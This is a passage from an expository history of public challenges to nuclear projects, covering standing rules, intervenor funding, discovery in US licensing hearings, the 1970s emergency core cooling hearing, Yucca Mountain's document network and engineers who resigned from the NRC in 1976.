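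The commissioners sat for 52 days in four cities and received 141 submissions. Government departments, Friends of the Earth, the Campaign for Non-Nuclear Futures and private citizens took part. Anyone present with an interest in a submission could question the person who made it, and did not need a lawyer to do so. The Treasury thought no decision would be necessary for 20 years, so it saw no point in giving evidence and did so only when the commissioners insisted. The commissioners also spent two months abroad, where they met about three-quarters of the people and organisations that the opponents' umbrella group had suggested.

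The case for reactors depended on a forecast that demand for electricity could reach 80,400 gigawatt-hours a year by 2000. Opponents attacked the official forecasts throughout the hearings, and officials had to defend them under cross-examination. Before the hearings ended, the electricity department had cut its estimate to between 60,000 and 70,000, and the government's planners had dropped nuclear power from their 15-year plan. Some people then asked whether the commission still needed to write a report.

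The New Zealand commission concluded that there was no case for an immediate commitment, though the country had a real chance of needing reactors early in the twenty-first century. The commissioners believed that their inquiry had changed official minds "probably as much as (if not more than) anything else". This was their own assessment, and slowing growth in electricity demand over the four years before they reported may also have changed minds. Still, a department can ignore a slowdown for some time if nobody makes it explain its figures in public. New Zealand generated less than 40,000 gigawatt-hours in 2000, and it has never built a nuclear power station.

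In 1974 Ontario's provincial power company, Ontario Hydro, announced that it would double its capacity in ten years, largely with nuclear and fossil-fuel plants. The premier, who faced an election, responded by setting up the Royal Commission on Electric Power Planning (1975), led by Porter, an engineer. The commission held preliminary meetings around the province, including one in Thunder Bay, then published nine papers on the issues and held its main hearings. It also paid some groups to take part.

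Porter accepted nuclear power in principle but thought the company's forecast of demand growth was too high. He expected demand to grow by 4 per cent a year rather than 5.2 per cent, according to *Royal Commission questions Ontario Hydro growth assumptions*, a summary in a trade journal. Over 20 years, that difference reduces the demand the company has to meet by about a fifth. Porter thought Ontario would need only three more nuclear stations by 2000, beyond those already running or under construction. Demand grew more slowly than either figure, and Ontario Hydro began only one more station, Darlington.

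Safety was harder for outsiders to investigate. In May 1978 someone leaked five internal documents on reactor safety to a campaign group, the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility (CCNR). The group wrote to Porter the next month. CCNR's *Nuclear Reactor Hazards* reports that a committee of the Ontario legislature held extensive hearings on reactor safety only after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

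### Uranium in Saskatchewan and British Columbia

The Cluff Lake inquiry in Saskatchewan was the one most explicitly asked two questions, one about a uranium mine that the French-owned company Amok wanted to open and the other about the future of the whole uranium industry. Churches and environmental groups argued against the mine and the industry, and federal environmental officials gave evidence in the general phase of the hearings. In May 1978 Judge Bayda and his colleagues answered yes to both questions, provided the province introduced adequate controls.

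Some of the controls had a real effect. *An Overview of Saskatchewan's Program for the Environmental Regulation of Uranium Mining*, by Barsi, says that earlier mills had run their tailings into lakes. On the inquiry's advice, the province moved pollution control from the department responsible for minerals to the environment department, which opened a new branch for it. Barsi ran that branch, so he had reason to speak well of it, but he gives a good example of the controls at work. Amok proposed to bury its most radioactive tailings in concrete vaults, but regulators refused, and the company had to store 2,916 vaults above ground until it found a better method.

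But the opponents had lost on the larger question, which weakened their position at the next mine. When Saskatchewan held another inquiry in 1980 and 1981, into a mine at Key Lake, the province had already settled that question and was not going to reopen it.

British Columbia asked a much narrower question. Bates, a physician, and two colleagues were to examine whether the existing rules were good enough, not whether the province should have uranium mines. In 1979 they held hearings in towns near the deposits, where residents, doctors and Indigenous groups spoke against mining. They then began technical hearings in Vancouver. In February 1980, before these finished, the premier announced a seven-year moratorium on uranium mining and exploration and ended the hearings. The commissioners published a report that October based on the evidence they had.

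The moratorium was the clearest victory for challengers in any of the Canadian inquiries, although no finding supported it. The hearings had given opponents a reason to organise and a place to be heard, and the government decided that the mines were not worth the trouble. The lack of a finding also made the moratorium easy to drop, and it lapsed in 1987. The province imposed a new ban in 2008, and no uranium mine has opened there.

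### Whether a wider question helped

A broad question let challengers raise their real objections. At Ranger and in New Zealand, the challengers helped to broaden the question because the commissioners were willing to interpret their terms of reference generously. But the challengers' influence over the result depended much more on what kind of answer the commissioners could give than on how broad the question was.

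Challengers had the most success when they disputed forecasts. A planned power station needs a forecast to justify it, and once officials had abandoned theirs, ministers had little left to choose between. Findings about hazards left governments more choice. Fox and Bayda both concluded, in effect, that uranium mining was acceptable if the government controlled it properly. A government can approve mining on that basis at once and work out the controls later, when the industry is already in place. At Ranger, the detailed conditions in the second report bound the government more tightly than the broad warnings in the first.

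How far each government had already committed itself also mattered. New Zealand had not ordered a reactor, so it could easily change its mind. The Australian government was a partner in the Ranger project and signed a contract during the inquiry. Holding an inquiry early helps only if ministers wait for it to finish before committing themselves, and the Australian commission had no power to make them wait.

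South Australia later held such an inquiry under better conditions. In 2015 its Labor government appointed Kevin Scarce, a former naval officer and state governor, to consider every part of the nuclear industry before any company had applied to build anything. He heard more than 120 witnesses and reported in May 2016 that a nuclear power station would not be profitable in the state under the existing market rules, but that a store for other countries' spent fuel could make a profit of more than A$100 billion over 120 years. He recommended that the state pursue the store if the public consented.

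The premier, Jay Weatherill, then put the commission's findings to a citizens' jury of more than 300 people, which none of the governments in the 1970s had done. Two-thirds of the jurors rejected the store under any circumstances. They doubted the revenue estimates, which came largely from one team of consultants, and objected that Aboriginal communities had not consented. The opposition party also withdrew its support. Weatherill talked for a while of holding a referendum, but in 2017 he abandoned the plan for the store, and the state kept its legal ban.

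## Who may take part, and who pays

The commissions in Australia, Canada and New Zealand heard almost anyone who asked to speak. American licensing boards, whose rulings are binding, are much stricter about who may bring a dispute. For people who were allowed to take part, the next difficulty was usually paying for it.

### Standing in American hearings

Section 189a of the US Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to hold a hearing on a licence if "any person whose interest may be affected" asks for one, and to admit that person as a party. Congress did not define an interest. The NRC did so in 1976, in a case about the Pebble Springs plant planned for Oregon, by borrowing two tests from the federal courts:

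1. The licence must have injured the petitioner, or be likely to. An academic interest in the subject is not enough.
2. The injury must fall within the "zone of interests" that the relevant law protects. If a law dealt only with safety, for example, a complaint about the view would fail.

Under the first test, the petitioner must also show that the harm would result from the licence and that a favourable decision would probably prevent it. An interest that most citizens share, such as a customer's wish for cheap electricity, does not count. An organisation can qualify if the harm would affect the organisation itself or a member who has authorised it to act.

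Unlike the courts, the NRC did not have to apply such tests. NRC's *The History of Nuclear Regulatory Commission Standing and Contention Admissibility Standards* explains that the commissioners adopted them because a hearing benefits from opponents with something at stake. Once admitted, opponents can also raise issues beyond their own grievance, if winning on those issues could stop the licence. For example, a farmer admitted because a reactor might contaminate her land can also challenge its backup generators.

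The NRC presumes that anyone who lives or often spends time within 50 miles of a power reactor has standing in a case about building or operating it or renewing its licence. Most people who want to contest a reactor therefore do not have to prove an injury. A 50-mile circle covers about 7,900 square miles, roughly the area of Wales. The circle around the Indian Point plant included most of New York City.

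In 2009 the companies behind two proposed reactors, Calvert Cliffs 3 in Maryland and Fermi 3 in Michigan, challenged the presumption. Federal courts by then required an injury to be "actual or imminent", and the companies argued that a serious accident was so improbable that any harm to the neighbours was hypothetical. The commissioners rejected this argument, reasoning that a release of radioactive material would pose a realistic threat to people within 50 miles, however unlikely the release was.

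The Calvert Cliffs licensing board added the practical reason that the only estimate of accident probability available when petitioners file is the one in the application. If standing depended on that estimate, the applicant's answer to the main safety question would determine who could dispute it.

### One petitioner who qualified and one who did not

Two rulings the commissioners issued on the same day, both in the NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issuances* (1998), show how the tests apply to decisions about something smaller than a new reactor.

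The first case concerned Yankee Rowe, a closed plant in Massachusetts. Its owner wanted approval for a plan to clean up the site and end the licence. The licensing board had found that three petitioners all lacked standing, but the commissioners admitted two of them. The petitioners argued that a poor clean-up could damage the health of people who lived or spent time nearby, spoil their enjoyment of the area and lower the value of their property. Courts accepted all of these as injuries. Poor radiation monitoring under the plan could plausibly cause them, and a better plan could prevent them.

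The plan would have little immediate effect, but approving it would settle how the company measured leftover contamination. Nobody could reopen that question when the licence ended, so the neighbours' only chance to object was when the plan came up for approval. The commissioners also refused to make them prove that they would have a legal right to walk on the land years later, since nobody could prove that in advance.

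The second ruling concerned Millstone 3, a working reactor in Connecticut. A local group, the Citizens Regulatory Commission, opposed a licence amendment that recorded a new sump pump system. Its challenge failed because it could not show that the change had "obvious potential for offsite consequences", or that it posed a plausible risk to the group or to the member it represented. To challenge a minor amendment, a petitioner who lives near the reactor must still explain how that particular change could hurt someone.

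### Admission at the board's discretion

A rule based on injury can let in a neighbour who knows nothing about reactors and keep out a reactor expert who lives 500 miles away. The Pebble Springs decision therefore allowed boards to admit someone without standing who might still contribute. Boards were to weigh six factors:

| In favour of admission | Against admission |
|---|---|
| How far the petitioner would help to develop a sound record | Whether the petitioner could protect the interest in some other way |
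| The petitioner's property, financial or other interest | How far existing parties already represent that interest |
| How an order in the case might affect that interest | How far the petitioner would inappropriately broaden or delay the case |

James Tourtellotte, a senior NRC lawyer, complained in 1981 that boards used this power too freely and did not give their reasons. He wanted to abolish it, and a reform task force he chaired recommended doing so. The NRC kept the power but later restricted it sharply.

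The restriction came from a 1992 case about Envirocare, a waste site in Utah. The petitioner had no standing and nobody else had successfully asked to intervene, so admitting it would have created a hearing that would not otherwise have taken place. The board found no earlier case like this and refused, because the NRC's staff and the applicant were already dealing with the petitioner's concerns outside the hearing process. In 2004 the NRC made that outcome a general rule, so a board may now use its discretion to admit a petitioner without standing only if another petitioner has standing and an admissible contention. A national group of experts with no members near the plant can therefore join a hearing only if neighbours have started one.

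The NRC's March 2026 proposal to speed up contested hearings would change the deadlines considerably, but according to the law firm Pillsbury, it would not materially change the standing requirements.

### NRC v. Texas

Failing to become a party also has consequences after the licence is issued, as the Supreme Court's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission et al. v. Texas et al* (2025) shows. In 2018 Interim Storage Partners applied to store spent nuclear fuel in west Texas. Fasken Land and Minerals, which grazes cattle and runs oil and gas wells in the region, petitioned to intervene. The NRC accepted that the project might affect Fasken but refused to admit the company as a party because it had not raised an admissible contention. Fasken challenged the refusal in a federal appeals court in Washington and lost. The state of Texas sent the NRC critical comments on the environmental review but never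 petitioned to intervene.

After the NRC granted the licence in 2021, Texas and Fasken sued in a different appeals court, arguing that the NRC had no authority to license a private store away from a reactor. The court agreed and cancelled the licence.

In June 2025 the Supreme Court reversed the decision by six votes to three, without ruling on whether the licence was lawful. The law on appeals against NRC licences allows only a "party aggrieved" to sue. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that the only parties are the applicant and those the NRC has admitted as intervenors, and that someone who sends in comments is more like a person who files a brief in someone else's lawsuit. A rejected petitioner can ask a court to review the rejection, as Fasken had done, but can contest the licence itself only if that challenge succeeds.

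Justice Gorsuch, in dissent, thought that Texas and Fasken had become parties by taking part in the environmental review, which the NRC had to complete before it could issue the licence. He added that section 189a requires the NRC to admit anyone whose interest may be affected. The NRC had found that Fasken met that condition but then excluded it under the agency's own rules on contentions. Gorsuch objected to letting an agency decide who may challenge it in court.

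The majority fairly replied that Fasken had never argued in the first case that the NRC's rules contradicted the statute. But Fasken's failure to argue this does not make the rules consistent with the statute. The majority also cited a 1990 appeals court decision that had upheld the rules. The dissent noted that this decision relied partly on a doctrine of deference to agencies that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024, so a future petitioner could try the argument again.

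For now, anyone who might want to challenge an NRC licence in court has to prepare a full petition at the start, before the staff have finished their review. Texas had more than enough money to do this, but a group of residents may learn only after the deadline that a court challenge depends on the petition.

### The open door in Britain

British planning inquiries have no test like the American one for standing. The procedural rules give the applicant, the local councils and some landowners a right to appear, and let the inspector hear anyone else, which inspectors seldom refuse to do. At Windscale, neither the Isle of Man government nor Friends of the Earth had to prove that the plant would injure them. In an American hearing, Friends of the Earth would have needed a member near the site. Someone worried only about the spread of nuclear weapons would probably have had no standing, because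 everyone shares that danger.

An inspector can let anyone take part more easily than an American board can, because the inspector can hear a weak objection and give it little weight, while the board has to decide each point it admits. Germany combines the two approaches. Anyone may submit a written objection before the deadline, but a person can sue over the licence afterwards only by showing that it may infringe their own rights.

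### What a serious challenge costs

Speaking at a British inquiry for an afternoon costs almost nothing. To contest an applicant's case properly, a group needs lawyers who can attend most of the hearing, which lasted 100 days at Windscale and 340 at Sizewell B. It also needs engineers, radiation specialists or economists to read the application, write evidence and face cross-examination, and it must pay for transcripts, copying and travel. Some experts work unpaid, but few can do so for months.

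An American group has to spend part of this money before it knows whether the board will admit it, because a contention now needs supporting facts or expert opinion from the start. The NRC's autumn 2026 rule will add to this pressure. Its shorter deadlines require more work early in the case, according to *Up & Atom*, the law firm Morgan Lewis's blog on nuclear regulation. An applicant can budget for that work years ahead, while its opponents might not start raising money until the NRC announces the application.

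The NRC has made few allowances for poorer parties. In 1981 the commissioners told licensing boards to consider participants' circumstances, but added that having fewer resources did not relieve a party of its obligations. The commissioners relax some standards for people without lawyers but still hold them to deadlines.

### Britain and the United States refuse to pay

Before the Sizewell B inquiry, objectors asked the British government to fund their case. They put their arguments to the inspector, Layfield, at a preliminary meeting in June 1982, and he passed them on to Nigel Lawson, the Energy Secretary. In July, Lawson told MPs that he had already made his views known but would consider Layfield's letter (Hansard, 1982). He then refused the funding. The objectors had to rely on donations, volunteers and whatever local councils chose to spend on their own cases. The applicant, the state-owned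 Central Electricity Generating Board, could recover its costs from its customers, some of whom were objectors.

Losing at a British planning inquiry does not normally add to an objector's costs, because each side pays its own unless someone behaves unreasonably. In court, the loser usually pays the winner's costs as well, which can deter small groups. Since 2013, rules for environmental cases in England and Wales have normally limited this liability to £5,000 for an individual and £10,000 for an organisation.

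In February 1976 the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, advised that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had the power to pay participants who could not afford to take part, if it needed their contribution. That November the NRC decided not to fund intervenors in licensing cases without clearer direction from Congress.

Congress instead used its spending act for 1981 to prohibit the NRC from paying intervenors' expenses. The House committee that handled the bill was impatient with the agency's slow licensing after the Three Mile Island accident, and reminded it that Congress had already decided in favour of nuclear power. The NRC had just begun to give intervenors free transcripts, but stopped after the Comptroller General found that even this broke the ban. Congress made the ban permanent in 1992.

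### The Canadian alternative

Canada took the opposite course, beginning with an inquiry into a gas pipeline. From 1974 to 1977, Thomas Berger, a judge, examined a plan to bring Arctic gas south through the Mackenzie Valley. On his recommendation, the federal government paid about C$1.8 million to Indigenous organisations, environmental groups, northern towns and local businesses so they could take part.

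Berger required any group seeking a grant to represent a clear interest that needed to be heard separately at the inquiry, and to have a record of commitment to it. The group also had to lack the money to do the work itself, and had to explain how it would spend and account for the grant. The environmental groups formed a joint body instead of each hiring its own experts.

Berger recommended a permanent ban on pipelines across the northern Yukon and a ten-year delay for one through the valley, so that the government could settle Indigenous land claims first. The gas pipeline was never built.

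Ontario went further in 1988 with the Intervenor Funding Project Act, which made applicants pay. Before a hearing of the province's energy or environmental assessment board, a separate panel decided which groups should get money and how much, and the applicant had to provide it in advance. The conditions resembled Berger's, but groups also had to show that they had looked for money elsewhere and tried to work with other groups.

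The law's largest test was a 25-year plan by Ontario Hydro that included up to ten new reactors. The panel awarded more than C$20 million to the plan's challengers. In January 1993, as demand for electricity fell, the company withdrew the plan before the board ruled on it. Ontario let the law expire in 1996.

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the current federal regulator, has had a participant funding programme since 2011. The nuclear industry pays for it through licence fees, and an outside committee recommends the awards. Anyone with an interest in the case or useful expertise can apply to intervene. Intervenors usually get about ten minutes to speak. They can use the funding to pay for an expert report, but they cannot cross-examine the applicant, so only the commissioners can question the company about the report.

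### Whether public money improves a challenge

The best argument for funding challengers is that the public already pays for the other side, because a power company usually passes the cost of its lawyers and consultants on to its customers. The decision-maker also needs the help, since an inspector or judge who hears only one well-prepared case has little chance of noticing what it leaves out.

Opponents reply that taxpayers should not have to finance campaigns they disagree with, and that paid intervenors have less reason to settle or finish quickly. Someone must also choose which groups deserve the money, and a group that depends on the government or the applicant for money may become more cautious. In the United States, the NRC's defenders could add that its staff already represent the public, but this argument is weaker in a contested hearing, where the staff have often concluded that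 the applicant should get its licence and argue for it.

Conditions like Berger's deal with some of these objections by excluding groups that merely repeat one another and making the rest account for their spending. They do less to prevent delay, and Ontario's experience shows how expensive a long hearing can become when both sides have money.

The evidence on quality is suggestive at best. Berger thought the funding had proved worthwhile, but he had chosen the recipients himself. Ontario Hydro withdrew its plan when demand fell, so the largest set of grants never led to a decision that could show their effect.

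In 1982 Paul Cotter, the chief judge of the American licensing boards, described intervenors who knew little about nuclear power, called no witnesses of their own and tried to build a case by questioning the applicant's witnesses. The NRC regarded this as an abuse and later made contentions harder to admit. But intervenors would probably behave this way if they had a right to cross-examine and no money for experts. Some of them surely had no case, and funding would not have given them one. The NRC never found out how many of the others had a good case but could not afford to prepare it.

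An inquiry can also spend money on its own investigations, as Parker did with his radiation tests at Windscale. This is cheaper than funding several groups, and both sides may trust the result more. But the inspector then chooses what to investigate. In 1979 the West German state of Lower Saxony instead paid a group of critical scientists to examine plans for a nuclear site at Gorleben.

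## Getting documents and questioning witnesses in US hearings

An intervenor in an American licensing hearing could demand the applicant's internal papers and question its experts before the hearing began. The objectors at Windscale had no such rights and depended on what BNFL produced under pressure. The AEC adopted the court-like American procedure in the 1950s. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (2004), the AEC expected sworn testimony and cross-examination to settle complex safety questions better and to build public confidence. Formal hearings also helped it answer doubts about its double role as promoter and regulator of nuclear power.

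### From written questions to proposed findings

In the 1970s, an intervenor could start using these powers once the board had admitted its contention, though the NRC later cut them back. An intervenor contending that a plant's backup generators were unreliable would usually begin with interrogatories, written questions that the applicant had to answer under oath, normally within two weeks. The intervenor could ask who had tested the generators, how often they had failed to start and which experts the applicant planned to call. The answers helped it decide which documents to request, such as test logs or letters from the manufacturer.

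The group's lawyer could then take depositions, questioning people under oath before the hearing while a stenographer recorded the answers. Depositions were expensive, but they let the lawyer see how an expert would cope with hostile questions, and a witness who later gave a different account had to explain why. If someone outside the case, such as an engineer at the generator factory, had useful evidence, the board could issue a subpoena ordering them to testify or hand over documents. The applicant could use the same methods against the intervenor.

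The agency's own staff had more protection. They had to answer written questions only if the board found the answers necessary for a proper decision and unobtainable elsewhere. The agency also chose which of its staff would testify, and a board could call others only in exceptional circumstances. This made staff members who disagreed with the official position the hardest witnesses to question. In its 1981 guidance to the boards, the NRC said discovery could shorten hearings by narrowing the dispute, but complained that the number of written questions in some cases was delaying hearings.

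Experts submitted their main testimony in writing, so much of the hearing consisted of cross-examination. An intervenor could question both the applicant's experts and the staff's. A 1975 ruling on the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota also let an intervenor ask about other parties' contentions if it had an interest in the outcome.

After the hearing, each party filed proposed findings, a draft of the facts and legal conclusions it wanted the board to adopt, with references to the transcript. The applicant filed first because it had to prove its case. An intervenor that filed nothing risked losing its contention by default, so a group of volunteers might have to search thousands of pages of transcript.

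### Emergency cooling becomes a national dispute

The largest test of these methods in the 1970s was a hearing about a general safety rule, where the challengers had to bargain for the right to use them.

The rule concerned emergency core cooling. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, other pumps must quickly supply more. The fuel sits in thin metal tubes called cladding. Hot steam oxidises the cladding and makes it brittle, so it can shatter when cold water reaches it. If the fragments stop water from flowing between the fuel rods, the core may melt.

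In tests on a small model in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, the emergency water flowed out through the broken pipe instead of cooling the core. The AEC issued interim criteria in June 1971 without a hearing. The most important one limited the calculated temperature of the cladding to 2,300°F (1,260°C). The next month the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a halt to new operating licences.

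UCS was also contesting the licence for the Pilgrim plant in its own state. According to the appeals court ruling in that case, *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Atomic Energy Commission* (McGowan, 1974), the board rejected 17 of UCS's 31 contentions, UCS gave up three, and one went to a hearing. The board treated the other ten as attacks on the AEC's rules, which a licensing board normally cannot overturn. In November 1971 the AEC announced a separate hearing on the interim criteria, and the Pilgrim board dropped the subject.

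Pilgrim received its full-power licence in September 1972, while the general hearing was still going on. UCS argued that the AEC should have waited or limited the plant's power. The court disagreed, because that would have let intervenors stop all licensing just by challenging a rule. It made sense to settle a question common to every reactor only once, but Pilgrim's neighbours did not get an answer until 15 months after the plant was licensed.

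### Bargaining for the right to ask questions

The AEC had planned a hearing like a congressional committee's, at which participants would mainly make statements. Cherry (1971), a Chicago lawyer who represented several intervenors, wrote to the AEC that December, offering that he and eight colleagues would take their general challenges to the criteria out of the individual licensing cases if the AEC gave them the rights of parties at a trial. He said they might otherwise sue. The AEC agreed to combine congressional and trial-style procedures, and its *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973) called the combination an experiment.

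| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Cross-examination of witnesses | Allowed, if the questions were relevant |
| A decision based on the hearing record | Granted |
| Documents before the hearing | No formal discovery, but the AEC released more than 50,000 pages, some of them during the hearing |
| Power to subpoena experts | Refused, but the AEC staff presented 12 witnesses from its laboratories and contractors |
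| Reactor manufacturers as participants | All four took part |
| A new chairman or a larger panel | Refused |

About 60 citizens' groups joined as the Consolidated National Intervenors, with UCS as their technical arm. They had very few scientists. Cherry complained that the people he needed to prepare for the general hearing were busy with licensing cases at four plants.

### What the papers and the witnesses revealed

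The AEC could have withheld its internal memoranda as privileged, but in February 1972 the commissioners ordered their release. The challengers later received early drafts of the staff's testimony, consultants' criticisms of it, and more than 100 pages of a secretary's notes of discussions.

UCS emphasized two documents. One was a February 1971 memo in which the head of the AEC's reactor development division wrote that there was "no assurance" yet that emergency water would reach the fuel before the cladding melted. The other was a December 1971 letter from researchers at the AEC's Oak Ridge laboratory to the agency's director of regulation. UCS cited it as evidence that cladding could become dangerously brittle even below the 2,300°F limit.

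The hearing opened on 27 January 1972. The staff's witnesses included five people from Oak Ridge and seven from Aerojet Nuclear, the contractor that ran the Idaho tests, and some of them disagreed with the staff. Philip Rittenhouse, a fuel specialist at Oak Ridge, named more than two dozen colleagues who shared his doubts about the criteria. Curtis Haire, a research manager at Aerojet, testified that AEC headquarters restricted what his laboratory could report about unsolved safety problems, and he thought headquarters did this to avoid having to answer questions from the public. Two members of the regulatory staff, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, also disagreed with their agency's position. Rosen did not believe the computer programs could predict what would happen after a large pipe broke.

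Few of these witnesses wanted to shut reactors down. In *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a later appeals court ruling, Robinson (1975) noted that the vast majority of witnesses thought the interim criteria gave reasonable assurance of safety. The AEC had admitted in 1971 that its calculations were incomplete, and said its cautious assumptions made up for this. But it had not told the public how many of its own researchers doubted that the assumptions were cautious enough.

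The challengers had less success with the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the AEC's outside experts. In *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972), a letter to the AEC's chairman, the committee insisted on advising the public only through written reports that its members had agreed on. The commissioners let the challengers send it written questions instead, which meant that its fifteen members could agree on the wording of their reply and no lawyer could ask any of them a follow-up question. In that reply, the committee conceded that nobody had yet proved some parts of the analysis to be cautious, but it still thought that reactors could run safely.

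The hearings took 125 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript, according to the final rule in the Federal Register's *Rules and Regulations* (1974). The challengers spent more than 50 of those days questioning other participants' witnesses. They could not ask what might cause a pipe to break or how likely that was. The Atomic Energy Commission staff defended this restriction by arguing that the rule was about whether the cooling system would work once an accident had happened.

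### How much the challengers changed

The commissioners announced the final criteria on 28 December 1973:

| | Interim criteria, 1971 | Final criteria, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cladding temperature | 2,300°F | 2,200°F (1,204°C) |
| Oxidation at any point on the cladding | No separate limit | 17 per cent of the thickness |
| Reaction of all the cladding with water or steam | 1 per cent | Same limit, in terms of the hydrogen produced |
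| Shape of the core and long-term cooling | Core must stay coolable | Same aim, in different words |
| Swelling and bursting of cladding | No explicit general requirement | Calculations must include them |

Companies had six months to submit new calculations for plants already in operation, and might then have to restrict how they ran them.

The new limits came mainly from experiments at Oak Ridge, according to *The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria* (Hache and Chung, 2001), which traced them through the hearing's records. A researcher named Hobson had heated pieces of cladding in steam, cooled them in water and squeezed rings cut from them. Oxidation makes the outer layers brittle, so engineers had expected a ring's strength to depend on how much ductile metal remained inside. But six samples heated to 2,400°F for only two minutes broke without bending, although the inner layer still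 made up more than 65 per cent of their thickness. At that temperature, the inner metal had also absorbed enough oxygen to become brittle. A limit on oxidation was therefore not enough, so the commissioners added the 2,200°F limit to keep the inner layer ductile.

The best argument against giving the challengers much credit is that the AEC's own laboratory did the experiments, and the AEC had said in 1971 that new results might lead it to change the temperature limit. The commissioners also found "a remarkable uniformity of opinion" about the 17 per cent limit, including among the manufacturers.

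The timing gives more support to the view that the challengers influenced the staff. The staff defended the interim criteria when the hearing opened but had proposed the lower temperature by October 1972. In between, they saw new test results and watched laboratory scientists disagree with them in public, and it is hard to separate the two influences. But the Oak Ridge letter had reached the AEC before the hearing and had not changed the staff's position.

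The challengers can take more credit for the hearing itself. The AEC called it after intervenors had raised emergency cooling in one licensing case after another, and allowed cross-examination after Cherry and his colleagues demanded it. In *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems*, Ford and Kendall (1974), UCS's two leading critics of the criteria, wrote that no earlier public hearing had let outsiders investigate how the AEC made its safety policy. They were not neutral, but the AEC's staff also described the release of documents as extraordinary.

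Later research supported both sides on different points. In December 1978 the AEC's successors finally tested emergency cooling in a small working reactor in Idaho, running at about half power. The cladding stayed below 1,000°F. In 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission allowed more realistic calculations because new data showed that the required ones were more cautious than necessary, but it kept the limits of 2,200°F and 17 per cent.

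However, Hache and Chung found that the 17 per cent limit does not reliably keep fuel cladding ductile once the cladding has absorbed a lot of hydrogen, as can happen after a long time in a reactor. Apparently nobody at the hearing knew this. Cross-examination can reveal doubts that experts already have, but it cannot replace experiments that have not been done.

The narrow scope of the hearing also had a drawback. The new rule defined a loss-of-coolant accident as a break in a pipe, but at Three Mile Island in 1979 the water escaped through a valve that had stuck open, and the operators cut back emergency cooling because they misunderstood what was happening.

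### Closed files and the people who may see them

Intervenors in ordinary licensing cases could not expect the agency to open its files so widely. Companies could withhold trade secrets, such as the details of a computer program or the price of fuel, if they showed that they normally kept such information confidential, had a good reason to, and had not already made it public. Plans for protecting a plant against sabotage were even more sensitive, because publishing them could help an attacker.

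Boards usually handle closed files by issuing a protective order, which lets certain people see a file on strict conditions. The intervenor names its lawyers and experts, who sign a promise not to disclose the contents or use them for anything but the case. The order may also specify where they can read the file and whether they can copy it. If the material comes up at the hearing, the board sends everyone else out of the room and later publishes an edited version of its decision.

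In one dispute of this kind, a local group called the San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace wanted to challenge the security plan for the Diablo Canyon plant in California. In 1977 an NRC appeal board ruled that the group could see relevant parts of the plan, but only through an expert qualified to evaluate them. The board eventually held closed hearings on the plan and approved it.

Such an order lets a challenger test evidence it could not otherwise see, and the process can be fairly quick. In a 2025 case about the proposed Long Mott reactors in Texas, a group saw sensitive parts of the application 39 days after asking, according to the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2026). But the people who have signed cannot show the material to other scientists or explain to their own members exactly what is wrong. A small group may also struggle to recruit a suitable expert,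 particularly on security, where most specialists have worked for the industry or the government.

### Yucca Mountain's shared library

For Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste burial site in Nevada, the NRC tried to avoid long fights over documents by having all parties publish them in advance. In 1982 Congress gave the NRC three years, with a possible fourth, to decide on an application for a waste repository. The NRC had already promised a formal hearing, and ordinary discovery could have used up much of that time. It negotiated special rules with the Department of Energy (the applicant), Nevada, local governments, tribes, environmental groups and the industry, and adopted them in 1989.

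The original plan was for one central database. In 1998 the NRC replaced it with the Licensing Support Network, a website that searched collections held by each participant. Participants had to include three kinds of document:

- material they intended to rely on
- relevant material they knew of that did not support their position
- their reports and studies on the subject, including drafts they had circulated

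The department had to make its collection available at least six months before it applied for a licence. To become parties, Nevada and other challengers had to publish their own documents too. Participants could withhold privileged or confidential papers, but they had to list them so that others could challenge the decision to withhold them.

In 2004 the department certified that its collection was complete. Nevada objected, and a licensing board agreed that the department had not made a reasonable effort, partly because it had not reviewed a large store of old e-mails. The department did not certify the collection again until October 2007, when it contained about 3.5 million documents.

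Assembling the collection also exposed a problem with the science. While reviewing e-mails for the network, a contractor found messages from government scientists who had studied how much rainwater would seep into the mountain. In some, the scientists seemed to discuss inventing records to satisfy quality checks. The department disclosed the messages in 2005 and had another laboratory redo the work, but maintained that the original results were sound. Without the duty to publish, the department might never have looked at those messages.

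The system was less successful at saving time, because the parties argued for years about what belonged in the collection before there was an application. The department applied in June 2008, and licensing boards admitted nearly 300 contentions the next year. But a new administration decided to abandon the site, and the NRC suspended the case in 2011 before any witness had testified. The agency later moved the collection to its own online library, where anyone has been able to search it since 2016.

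## Engineers who resigned or spoke out as sources of evidence

In discovery, a challenger can get only the documents it knows to ask for. An intervenor could demand every test report on a pump, but it would not think to ask about an experiment in Sweden or a study a company had kept to itself. People who had worked for the manufacturer or the regulator knew about such research and could explain what it meant. The best-known insiders of the 1970s were four American engineers who resigned within three weeks of each other in early 1976. They went to the press, whereas the government scientists in the core cooling hearings had mostly voiced their doubts under questioning.

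### Four resignations

Robert Pollard, an electrical engineer at the NRC, coordinated its licensing review of Indian Point 3, a reactor on the Hudson River north of New York City. He handed in his resignation on 13 January. A few minutes later, a CBS interviewer asked the agency's chairman about Pollard's charges on camera, according to an NRC press release (1976).

One example in Pollard's *Report on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Reactor Safety Review Process* (1976) concerns pipes that pass through the containment, the sealed structure around a reactor. NRC rules required valves on these pipes that were locked shut or closed automatically, unless someone could justify another arrangement. At Indian Point 3, some valves stayed open until an operator closed them. When Pollard asked the agency's specialists why they had accepted this, they told him that they knew the design did not meet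 the rules, that other licensed plants were no different, and that it was too late to demand changes. But their published Safety Evaluation Report concluded that the design met "the intent" of the rules, and left out the valves that did not close automatically. Licensing boards and the public relied on that document, so Pollard thought the omission undermined the rest of the licensing process.

He had other complaints about the plant. Water from an accident could submerge valve motors that operators needed. A broken pipe could make a coolant pump spin so fast that its flywheel flew apart. Backup electrical equipment was too close to the equipment it was meant to replace, so one failure could disable both.

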